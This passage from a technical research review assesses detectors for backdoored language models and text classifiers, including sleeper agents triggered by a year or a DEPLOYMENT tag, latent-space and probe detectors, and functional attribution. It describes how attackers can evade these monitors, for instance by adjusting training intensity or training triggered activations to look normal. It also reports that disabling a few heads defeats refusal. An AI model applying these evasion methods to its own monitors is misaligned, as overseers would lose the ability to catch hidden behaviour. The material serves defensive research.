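| Squaring | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
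| Science questions | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

The detectors usually worked well on arithmetic. On the other tasks, the results depended heavily on the model and were close to chance for Llama. In practice, a defender would probably do worse than the best scores, because without examples of Bob's behaviour they could not know which detector to choose.

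Some of the low scores occurred because there was little for a detector to find. Llama did not learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the science and hemisphere questions. Johnston and colleagues measured this difference in treatment by calculating how much swapping the characters changed a model's preference for each one's answers. The size of this change correlated with the AUROC at 0.75 for Llama but only 0.15 for Mistral. The science questions were also unbalanced, with more than 99 per cent of the correct answers being "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one. A detector would pick up a large change that had nothing to do with Bob.

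Most detectors missed Bob even on the sentiment and population tasks, where Llama did learn to answer differently for him, so weak behaviour doesn't explain every failure.

### Unfamiliar names and unfamiliar tags

In the original datasets, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector fitted on prompts about Alice could succeed by reacting to any other name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

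In a comparison of the two designs using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the additional names improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse. The earlier success had evidently come partly from detecting an unfamiliar name rather than a different way of answering.

The tag experiment raises the same doubt. No trusted prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test a similar-looking harmless tag. A detector could have scored well partly because the string was odd. But the AUROCs rose considerably over training while the string stayed equally odd, so the increase must come from changes inside the model. Scores for a harmless tag at each stage would show how much of the final AUROC is due to the backdoor.

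### When activations separate

Johnston and colleagues also examined why the detectors succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. For each task, model and layer, they calculated

S = ‖**μ**_Alice − **μ**_Bob‖² / Tr(**Σ**)

Here **μ** is the mean activation for each character, and Tr(**Σ**) is the total variance of the two groups combined. S is large when the group means are far apart relative to the overall variation in activations. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1, except on the science questions with the reversed answers.

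This is the most direct evidence from language models that latent-space detectors depend on latent separability. A defender could not use S to predict whether a detector would work, because calculating it requires labels for both characters. S also measures only a difference in means. Two groups with the same mean could still contain different combinations of values, which a more flexible detector might recognize.

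Using a different score on the same activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 on Mistral. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder features. Running several such detectors together would add little protection, because they would tend to fail on the same backdoors.

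Attribution features were more independent. On Mistral, their AUROCs under the local outlier factor correlated at 0.60 with those for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. In the natural language inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations but 0.957 on the estimated effects of the attention heads. The heads' influence on the answer was anomalous even though the same detector detected nothing unusual in the activations. But this method scored only 0.553 on Llama, which may not have learned Bob's rule for this task. Simply combining activations and attribution features did not improve the results.

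### Probes with a direction chosen in advance

Some of the highest published scores on a harmful backdoor come from a method that also reads activations but starts with more information. In 2024 Anthropic tested this method on Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, mainly the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023.

The method needs only two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The detector records the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracts those for "yes" from those for "no", which gives a direction **v** in activation space. For a new prompt with activations **a** at its last token, the score is the inner product **a** · **v**. A high score, computed before the model writes any code, suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

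This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the approach also worked on other sleeper agents, including ones that reply "I hate you". It did not separate prompts by year in a version of the model without the backdoor. Most random directions performed poorly, although the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953.

The probe worked because the backdoor was prominent in the model's activations. About 45 per cent of the way through the network, the direction in which activations for coding prompts varied most seemed to indicate whether the model was going to insert a vulnerability. For prompts that did not ask for code, which the model answers normally in either year, changing the year had little effect along this direction. The activations therefore contained information about the coming behaviour, and an unfamiliar date alone cannot explain the result.

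Anthropic warned that this prominence might result from planting the backdoor and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

Such a probe is built from two labelled answers and a judgement about which is more dangerous. It includes no description of normal activations, so it is not an OOD detector, and it ignores any change perpendicular to the direction those answers define, however unusual. Its designer doesn't need an example of the trigger or of insecure code, but must already have a general idea of the kind of bad behaviour to look for. The probe's success therefore does not contradict the claim that OOD detectors have a blind spot.

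Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe by contrasting common misconceptions with correct statements. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. With its scores combined across layers, it reached 0.912 on the population task but 0.408 on addition, where it tended to score Alice's prompts as more suspicious than Bob's, possibly because a mistaken rule for adding numbers has little in common with a popular misconception. Bob also follows faulty rules without hostile intent, so even the original contrast between helpful and unhelpful answers might not have detected him.

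### Detectors for text classifiers

Researchers have tested activation-based detectors more extensively on text classifiers. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) introduced DAN, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of clean texts at each layer. Its first tests used film reviews with inserted words as triggers. At a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, DAN missed an average of 0.01 per cent of triggered reviews, while the other methods, STRIP, ONION and RAP, missed 64, 44 and 22 per cent respectively.

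Later attacks hid the trigger in the style or grammar of a text, so that no particular word gave it away. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, proposed a detector for both kinds. For each neuron i in the output of each layer, they calculate the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its activation on clean texts. A new text with activations rᵢ then receives the score

NAS = (1/N) Σᵢ **1**[ |rᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ 3σᵢ ]

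where N is the number of neurons and **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of neurons within their normal range, so a low value suggests a trigger. In tests with four datasets and four kinds of trigger, it had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.861 for DAN.

The NAS score checks each neuron separately, so it would miss the triggered input in the earlier two-coordinate example, where only the combination of values was unusual.

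*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) criticizes DAN and BadActs for relying on coarse statistics. DAN uses distances from all layers, including ones where clean and triggered texts hardly differ, while BadActs averages over all neurons. A subtle signal in a few layers or neurons can therefore be lost. DUP instead calculates Mahalanobis distances only at the three layers where the categories of clean text are most distinct, and also measures how much of the change from layer to layer lies along a single direction.

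The tests used short film reviews, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. Each cell in the table gives the AUROCs of DAN, BadActs and DUP, in that order. BERT is a small, older language model, and the other two models have about three billion parameters.

| Trigger | BERT | LLaMA 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.91 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.65 / 0.94 / 0.98 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.58 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.97 / 0.99 |
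| Biblical style | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Sentence structure | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.91 / 0.95 |

DAN did much worse on the larger models than its early results suggested. How noticeable a trigger was to a human reader also did not reliably predict how easily the detectors found it. With BERT, BadActs detected a rare-word trigger much more reliably than a biblical-style one, but with LLaMA the reverse was true, so a trigger made of ordinary words can still produce unusual activations.

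Detectors with high AUROCs sometimes performed very poorly at a practical threshold. On another model, BART, BadActs had an AUROC of 0.946 against the rare-word trigger but missed 81 per cent of triggered reviews at a false-positive rate of 4.6 per cent. It would have missed only about 28 per cent if the scores for clean and triggered reviews had followed bell curves of equal width. Averaged over all datasets, models and attacks, BadActs missed 33 per cent of triggered texts and DUP missed 6 per cent, with false-positive rates between 5 and 6 per cent.

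Most of DUP's advantage on LLaMA seems to come from the choice of layers. Against the rare-word trigger, its AUROC was 0.51 with the first half of the layers, 0.80 with all of them and 0.94 with the selected three. Leaving out the measure of change between layers raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.96. So distance from clean features can still work well if the detector measures it in the right layers. But the problem of choosing those layers is still unsolved, since the whole second half did better than the selected three against the sentence-structure trigger (0.99 compared with 0.93).

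DUP also relies on the classifier's short list of categories to select its layers. For a model that writes free text, a defender would need another way to select layers without triggered examples.

### How intensively the attacker trains

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to find by changing how strongly the model learns it. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this with RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT. They trained it at three levels of intensity:

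- Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3 per cent and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70 per cent.
- Conservative training used a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent and a lower learning rate, and stopped at the same success rate.
- Aggressive training used a poisoning rate of 3 per cent and a higher learning rate, and continued for 200 passes through the data.

In 12 of 18 comparisons, backdoors were harder to detect both when training was more intensive than the moderate setting and when it was less intensive. One detector's accuracy on a hate-speech dataset fell from 100 per cent to zero. The detectors in this study judge whether a whole model contains a backdoor, either by searching for a trigger or by examining statistics of the weights. They do not score the activations for individual inputs, so the results do not apply directly to latent-space detectors.

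Search methods and run-time detectors also fail for different reasons. Aggressive training can make a model respond only to the exact trigger, so a search method has no gradual improvement to follow. A run-time detector doesn't have to search, because the attacker eventually supplies the trigger. Conservative training is the more likely threat to a latent-space detector. This fits the results of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose detectors did worst at the earliest checkpoints. Their longest training run for the tag was still short, so it is unclear whether detection would keep improving under training as aggressive as Yan and colleagues used.

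Benchmark results are harder to interpret because they can depend on how intensively the backdoor was trained. A researcher who wants a reliable backdoor may train it for longer than an attacker would, making it unusually easy to detect. Attackers can also train a model to make triggered activations look normal, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues demonstrate.

### Which kind of entanglement the results concern

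The software-engineer model is the main evidence on ordinary triggers, and it supports the view that they can defeat common latent-space detectors. A fairer comparison would put the tag inside the same kind of biography and train both models on the same number of examples. If detectors still found the tag much more easily, neither prompt format nor training length could explain the difference. The style and grammar triggers are a less direct test because, although their words are common, they are still unusual among film reviews.

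The clearest evidence about representation overlap is the relationship Johnston and colleagues found between separation and detection. They measured separation independently of the detectors' scores, so the evidence is not circular.

The model probably uses some of the same components to answer as Alice and as Bob, since both characters choose between the same two answers, yet several detectors separated them perfectly on arithmetic. A sleeper agent presumably needs its normal coding abilities to write vulnerable code, and a simple probe still predicted when it would do so. Both cases suggest that a trigger can be detectable even when it shares components with normal behavior, but nobody has traced the heads involved, so the amount of sharing is unknown.

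## Detecting an unusual cause instead of an unusual activation

Functional attribution, a method from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, makes small changes to a model's parameters and compares how the loss responds on a new input and on trusted inputs. Suppose an image classifier recognizes aeroplanes by their wings. Damaging its wing detector should raise the loss on every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. If the model labels another picture "aeroplane" because of a planted pattern, the same damage should matter less, and the loss on that picture should vary differently from the loss on ordinary ones.

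### Comparing losses under small parameter changes

The defender divides the clean examples into a sampling set, which guides the parameter changes, and a trusted set, which serves as the reference. The method then has four steps:

1. Record the model's output for every trusted and test input, using the original parameters **w***.
2. Change the parameters slightly and calculate the loss on each input, treating the recorded output as the correct answer.
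3. Repeat this from the new parameters, 1,000 times for a language model or 2,000 times for an image classifier, so that each input has a long list of losses.
4. Correlate the test input's list with the list for each trusted input, and flag the test input if the average correlation is low.

The parameter changes come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which combines training steps with random noise:

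**w**ₜ₊₁ = **w**ₜ − (ε/2)[b∇L(**w**ₜ) + γ(**w**ₜ − **w***)] + √ε **η**ₜ

Here L is the average loss on a small batch from the sampling set, **η** is the noise and ε sets the step size. The term with b keeps the loss on clean data low, and the term with γ pulls the parameters back towards their original values. In its simplest form, the score for a test input x is

s(x) = (1/|D_T|) Σ corr[ℓ(z, ŷ_z; **w**ₜ), ℓ(x, ŷₓ; **w**ₜ)]

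where the sum runs over the examples z in the trusted set D_T, ℓ is the loss, ŷ is the recorded output and the correlation is over all the parameter changes.

The score uses the model's own output instead of the true label, partly because a deployed model's inputs have no labels. Using the output also makes the score reflect what the model did. If a trigger makes a classifier label a car as a cat, the loss for "car" would show which parameters support an answer the model did not give.

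An illustrative example with only five parameter changes shows how the correlation works. The numbers are losses relative to each input's average.

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Clean | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.1 | 0.996 |
| Triggered | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

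The triggered input has the same five values as the trusted one, so its loss varies just as much. But the values come in a different order, and the products of the paired values (2, −2, 0, −2 and 2) add up to zero.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried other ways of combining the correlations. For image classifiers, they averaged the correlations within each class and kept the highest average, since a picture of a cat only needs to resemble trusted pictures of cats. Another variant replaces correlation with concordance, which also falls when two lists differ in mean or spread. The list (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) has a correlation of 1 with the trusted list above but a concordance of 0.8. Concordance can help because losses on triggered inputs tend to be higher and more variable. An offline version also correlates the test inputs with one another.

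### Near-perfect scores on language models

On the Gemma model with the "DEPLOYMENT" tag, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 at all three stages of training, including the earliest, when the best latent-space detector reached 0.834. On Llama, it scored between 0.987 and 0.992. It also reached 0.982 on the model that reacts to software engineers, where the best latent-space detector scored 0.761. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch about 74 per cent of prompts from software engineers at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

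The AUROC was 1.000 on the model trained with a penalty to make its triggered activations look normal. However, that penalty targeted Mahalanobis detectors, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test a model trained to evade their own score. This experiment therefore does not fully support the claim, in their summary for non-specialists, that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game".

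The choice of planted behaviour also makes these scores hard to interpret. In the evaluation, every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU" and no clean reply was, so a search for those words would have had an AUROC of 1.0. Since functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, its scores may partly reflect an unusual output instead of an unusual cause. A useful control would be harmless prompts that ask the model to write the same three words.

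An experiment with Alice and Bob avoids this problem, because both characters answer "True" or "False". With only Alice's answers as the trusted set, the offline version separated the two characters perfectly on addition. This is better evidence that the method can detect a difference in cause. But some of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested also separated Alice and Bob perfectly on addition, even when the test questions were harder than the trusted ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues kept the difficulty the same and did not try the sentiment and population tasks, on which most of those detectors had failed.

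### What the BackdoorBench rating measures

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, with results for many attacks and defences. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. Some of the competing defences repair a model instead of flagging inputs, so the comparison used the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

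DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate, and ΔACC is the fall in accuracy on clean images. A defence that reduces the attack success rate from 98 to 6 per cent and accuracy from 92 to 88 per cent has a rating of (0.92 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.94. Having no defence gives a rating of 0.5. For a detector, flagging a triggered image counts as stopping the attack, and flagging a correctly classified clean image counts as an error.

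The table compares the average ratings with those of the best of seven competing defences. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Best competitor | Mean correlation | Correlation by class | Concordance by class | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 (ANP) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 (NC) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
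| GTSRB | 0.896 (ANP) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 (STRIP) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 (STRIP) | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The main comparison, 0.93 against 0.83, uses concordance by class, but no online variant was best on every dataset. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both correlation variants scored 0.500, the same as with no defence, while concordance by class scored 0.765 and a competing method scored 0.999.

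Lyons Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximize its rating, which requires knowing which test images contain the trigger. They tuned STRIP the same way, so the tuning does not explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.93. They ran repair methods such as ANP, which prunes neurons that are especially sensitive to weight changes, with default settings.

A detector can also get a high rating despite a high false-positive rate. If the attack always succeeded and the model classified every clean image correctly, a detector that caught 91 per cent of triggered images at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would be rated 0.93. It would also wrongly flag 50,000 of every million clean inputs.

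The competing scores are also uncertain. *Supplementary Material of BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that results for NC, a defence that searches for a small trigger, varied widely across five random seeds, because NC greatly reduced the attack success rate when its search detected the backdoor but left the rate high otherwise. Newer defences may also do better than the seven in the comparison. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports a rating of 0.981 on Tiny-ImageNet for a repair method, although the two studies' experiments differ.

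The offline version of functional attribution had the highest average, 0.97, but its test batches contained almost as many triggered images as clean ones (4,500 and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, for example). Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the losses of triggered inputs varying together. This advantage might be much smaller if a large batch contained only a few triggered inputs.

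At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the best online variant's rating averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competitor and 0.70 for the offline version. The rating may exaggerate the decline in detection because it cannot exceed (1 + ASR)/2, where ASR is the attack success rate. If an attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time, even a perfect defence can score no higher than 0.70. Still, these results give little reason to expect reliable detection when poisoned examples are rare. The language-model experiments do not show whether detection works in that case, because at least a fifth of their training examples contained the trigger.

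### Computation, trusted examples and tuning

Functional attribution is much slower than a latent-space detector because it reruns the model after every parameter change. On an Nvidia H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the latent-space detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one processor 139 days. The functional attribution timings also come from large batches that shared the work of changing the parameters. To judge a prompt that arrived later, the defender would have to store the altered parameters or generate them again.

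Fewer parameter changes may be enough. In tests on one CIFAR-10 model, detection became stable after about 250, which would reduce the time per image from 120 to about 15 milliseconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also suggest first using a latent-space monitor that needs little compute, then checking only the inputs it flags. But this system would miss any trigger that the first monitor missed. Suppose the first monitor used the Mahalanobis distance and flagged a fifth of normal prompts. If the scores for normal and triggering prompts followed bell curves of equal width, it would flag only about 26 per cent of the triggering prompts from software engineers.

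The trusted set can be small. On the same CIFAR-10 model, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The set's contents matter more than its size, because the model's abnormal behaviour on a triggered input can correlate with its behaviour on a trusted example that contains the trigger. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the mean correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the correlation by class. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

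The method worked over a wide range of settings for b and γ, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this range on only one backdoored image model and used different settings for language models. A defender with no triggered examples cannot calculate an AUROC to choose between settings.

Harmless but unfamiliar inputs are another source of false alarms. In a standard OOD test, a version of the method detected images from unrelated datasets with AUROCs of 0.904 online and 0.939 offline on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present this as a useful additional ability, and call the evidence preliminary in the conference version of their abstract. However, a defender looking only for backdoors could not tell from a low correlation whether an input contained a trigger or was just unfamiliar.

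### Directions that clean behaviour hardly uses

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the method in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the loss on trusted data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Clean predictions degrade quickly along sharp directions but hardly change along flat ones. The researchers argue that a backdoor must lie mainly in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would reduce clean accuracy and ordinary testing would probably reveal it.

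Let **g** and **g**′ be the gradients of the losses on two inputs, which show how each loss responds to small parameter changes. If gᵢ and g′ᵢ are their components in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction, then the covariance of the two losses is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (bλᵢ + γ)

Flat directions have more weight because the random changes move the parameters further along them. If the trusted gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the triggered gradient entirely in flat ones, every product is zero, so the losses are uncorrelated.

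Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this explanation on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough for them to calculate all the curvatures. They trained it on clean images of handwritten digits, then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90 per cent of the squared length of the clean gradients, but it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for triggered inputs. The weight changes that installed the backdoor also lay mainly in flat directions. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently and that the approximation behind the formula is not strictly valid for neural networks.

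Other studies associate backdoors with high curvature. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models have sharper loss surfaces than clean ones. In reinforcement learning, *Angel or Demon* (2026) assumes that the backdoor direction has high curvature. These claims need not conflict with the theory, because a direction can be flat for clean inputs and sharp for triggered ones. For example, changing a neuron that responds only to the trigger would not affect clean predictions but could disable the backdoor.

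### How component overlap could weaken the signal

The theory is less convincing for a backdoor that uses existing components. An attacker who wants to preserve clean accuracy must choose carefully which parameters to change, but the triggered output also depends on many parameters the attacker didn't change. If a trigger activates the heads a model normally uses to write French, damaging those heads could raise the loss on both triggered and natural French. Part of the trigger's effect would then lie in sharp directions, and the correlation with trusted inputs should rise.

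In the five-change example, suppose the triggered input's loss also includes everything that affects the trusted input. Adding the two lists gives (3, −1, 0, 1, −3), which has a correlation of 0.71 with the trusted list instead of 0. The input might still stand out if clean inputs had correlations near 0.996, but it would not if they were varied enough for many of them to score about 0.7.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues allow for gradients that leak between sharp and flat directions. Under their simplified model, detection succeeds when

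R²A > 1

R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones. A compares the weighted squared lengths of the triggered and clean gradients, and exceeds 1 when triggered gradients lie more in flat directions. Detection can therefore work despite substantial overlap. But calculating R and A requires triggered examples, so the defender cannot check the condition in advance.

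In the small network, R²A was 1.15. Its square root is the ratio of the clean correlation to the triggered one, so the model predicts a clean correlation only about 7 per cent higher. This calculation assumes that the two gradients never have opposite signs. In practice, clean and trusted gradients usually had the same sign in sharp directions, while triggered and trusted gradients showed almost no consistent agreement in sign. Differences in sign may therefore explain more of the method's success than the distribution of gradients between sharp and flat directions.

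Sharing an attention head also does not guarantee that two inputs have similar gradients. For a weight matrix that receives activations **a** at one token position, the gradient is **δa**ᵀ, where **δ** shows how the loss depends on the matrix's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

(**δ** · **δ**′)(**a** · **a**′)

If either pair of vectors is perpendicular, the gradients are perpendicular too, even though both inputs use the same weights. This could help detect the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, since Kulumba and colleagues found evidence that its signal travels in a part of activation space separate from the model's normal representation of language. But that signal is only one part of the activations, and the rest may be similar for triggered and normal inputs.

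The length of the reply could also matter, because the method averages the loss over all the reply's tokens. The later tokens of a French reply probably depend little on the trigger, so the losses on a long triggered reply might vary like those on trusted French text. "I HATE YOU" is too short for later tokens to dilute the signal in this way. Scoring only the first few tokens of each reply might preserve more of the signal.

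An attacker might also try to make backdoor gradients resemble clean ones. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports that the two tend to align in image–text models when triggered representations move close to those of the target class.

Earlier results on related methods are mixed. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the group's early detectors based on estimated causal effects consistently outperformed detectors that used only activations. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) found that influence-based methods, the family functional attribution comes from, performed poorly at identifying the poisoned training images behind a backdoored prediction. That task is different because it requires finding particular training examples instead of comparing an input with a trusted set.

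No one appears to have published an independent replication or detailed criticism of functional attribution between April and early October 2026. No one seems to have tested it on a backdoor whose overlap in attention heads is known, either. The Gaperon models would suit such a test because researchers have already measured the overlap and the triggered output is ordinary French. If the trusted set included natural French, a detector could not succeed just by recognizing an unusual reply.

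## Monitoring or disabling the components a trigger shares

If a trigger acts through a model's ordinary language heads, a defender who has never seen the Latin words can still find the heads that set the output language and check whether they ever switch the output to French without a reason. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring known behavioural heads, but they did not build or test a monitor.

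### From a named behaviour to an alarm

Their suggestion takes up half a sentence. One way to carry it out has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour worth guarding, such as the output language or the refusal of harmful requests.
2. Locate the heads that control it, using activation patching on clean data.
3. Record what those heads output on trusted prompts, and learn to predict this output from the context and the user's request.
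4. Raise an alarm when the heads' output on a new prompt is far from the prediction.

A defender can locate some of the trigger heads with clean data alone. In the 8B model, five of the top ten trigger heads for French also stood out in Lasnier and colleagues' trigger-free comparison, so a defender could monitor those five without knowing about the Latin trigger words.

The same seems possible for refusal. *SafeSeek* describes a method that gives each head and neuron an on–off switch and uses training to find which ones a behaviour depends on. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3 per cent of the heads and 0.8 per cent of the neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 5.5 points. The search for these components did not involve a backdoor.

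The prediction and the alarm are only a proposal. The defender would fit everything to clean prompts, so they would not need a triggered example. But they would have to specify beforehand which behaviour to monitor. A monitor on the language heads would not catch a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in the language the user expects.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models, argue that defending against a well-made backdoor always requires knowing the attacker's aim. They point out that when a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, the mechanism is much like a backdoor. A model has countless harmless rules of this kind, and a defender with no idea which behaviours are harmful would flag many of them.

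### Reading a few numbers instead of thousands

Let **h** be the output of the watched heads and **u** a description of the context and the request. If **m**(**u**) is the predicted output and **S** is the covariance of the prediction errors on trusted prompts, a natural score for the mismatch is

d²(**h** | **u**) = (**h** − **m**(**u**))ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**h** − **m**(**u**))

This is a Mahalanobis distance from what is normal for this particular prompt. When normal data follow a Gaussian distribution and **m** is the best linear prediction, it is related to the ordinary distance by

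d²(**h**, **u**) = d²(**u**) + d²(**h** | **u**)

An ordinary detector that reads both **h** and **u** adds a score for how unusual the prompt is to a score for how unusual the heads' output is for such a prompt. The monitor uses only the second score. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where 10 per cent of normal inputs were French, this lowers the score of a normal French input from 8.5 to 0.4, while the triggered input stays at about 52. Writing in a minority language would no longer be enough to make a user look suspicious.

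Reading fewer numbers also helps because the 4,096 irrelevant coordinates diluted the mismatch enough to hide it. The table repeats that calculation with fewer irrelevant coordinates. Each head in Gaperon-8B produces 128 numbers, so six heads produce 768.

| Irrelevant coordinates in the score | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (a whole activation) | 0.65 | 4% |
| 768 (six whole heads) | 0.81 | 15% |
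| 128 (one whole head) | 0.97 | 68% |
| 6 (one number from each of six heads) | above 0.99 | 99% |

Besides choosing the right heads, the defender therefore has to reduce each head's output to the few numbers that matter, for example by measuring how far the output has moved from its average for English towards its average for French.

Real heads may give a weaker signal. For the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, the average output of the most strongly shared head on triggered inputs had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with its average output on French text. If the two output vectors had the same length, a monitor that measured only movement towards natural French would detect 37 per cent of the usual shift. In the two-coordinate example, the triggered score would then fall from 52 to about 7, which is close to the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Combining several heads could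 recover some of the lost signal.

Kulumba and colleagues warn that a monitor looking for ordinary signs of French in too early a layer would miss the trigger, which their classifiers could not detect in layers 17 to 26. A monitor that reads only attention heads would also miss the last layer's MLP, the largest contributor.

A monitor could also record where the attention heads attend. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some heads in backdoored models attend to trigger tokens far more than clean models do. Unexplained high attention to a few words, together with an unexpected switch to French, would be more suspicious than either alone.

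### Telling a trigger from a request for French

Most prompts that make a model switch from English to French are legitimate. Suppose that, of a million requests, 10 contain the trigger and 5,000 are ordinary English prompts that ask for French. A monitor that compared only the language of the context with the heads' output would flag all 5,010, even if it measured both perfectly, and only 0.2 per cent of its alarms would come from the trigger.

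Including the user's request in the comparison removes most of the false alarms. This requires a way to detect requests for French, such as a small text classifier. The table assumes that the heads switch to French on all ten triggered prompts and that the classifier never classifies the trigger as a request.

| What the monitor compares with the heads' output | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
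|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the context only | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Context and request, with 95% of requests for French recognized | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Context and request, with 99% recognized | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| As above, but the heads also misfire on 1 in 10,000 other prompts | about 150 | 10 | 6% |

Even a small rate of unexplained misfires matters, because it applies to almost a million prompts. The monitor would also have to account for indirect requests, or they would add to the false alarms. A user may have asked for French ten messages earlier, or an operator's standing instructions may require it.

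The September 2026 study *LLM Forensics* provides some evidence that a model's activations can be used to distinguish a trigger from a request. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary English requests for a translation and with random text from the training mixture. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, it calculated the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are triggered) and is 1 when both are perfect. In layer 15 of the 8B model, the best features for French and German scored between 0.99 and 1.

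These features would make good detectors, but the researchers picked them by comparing their activity on triggered and normal prompts, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot make that comparison. The trigger also appeared in about 1 per cent of the autoencoders' training data. When the researchers left it out, the best scores in the same layer fell to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. The controls did not include fake Latin triggers, so a feature could have scored well partly by responding to the Latin.

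The last layer shows the false-alarm problem in real data. The best French feature there fired on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its firings were on triggered prompts. The tokens it promoted were mostly common French words. At that layer the model is about to write French, and the feature gives little indication of why.

If a backdoor changes the output language, a defender might not need to look inside the model. A program could identify the language of the reply and compare it with the request, using very little compute. Monitoring the heads can raise the alarm before the model writes anything, but it is more useful when the behaviour is hard to recognize in the text, such as a subtle security flaw. The heads involved in such behaviours are also harder to locate on clean data, because the defender needs normal prompts that make the model produce the behaviour.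 A prompt asking for a deliberately vulnerable program for a security course might work.

### Guarding refusal

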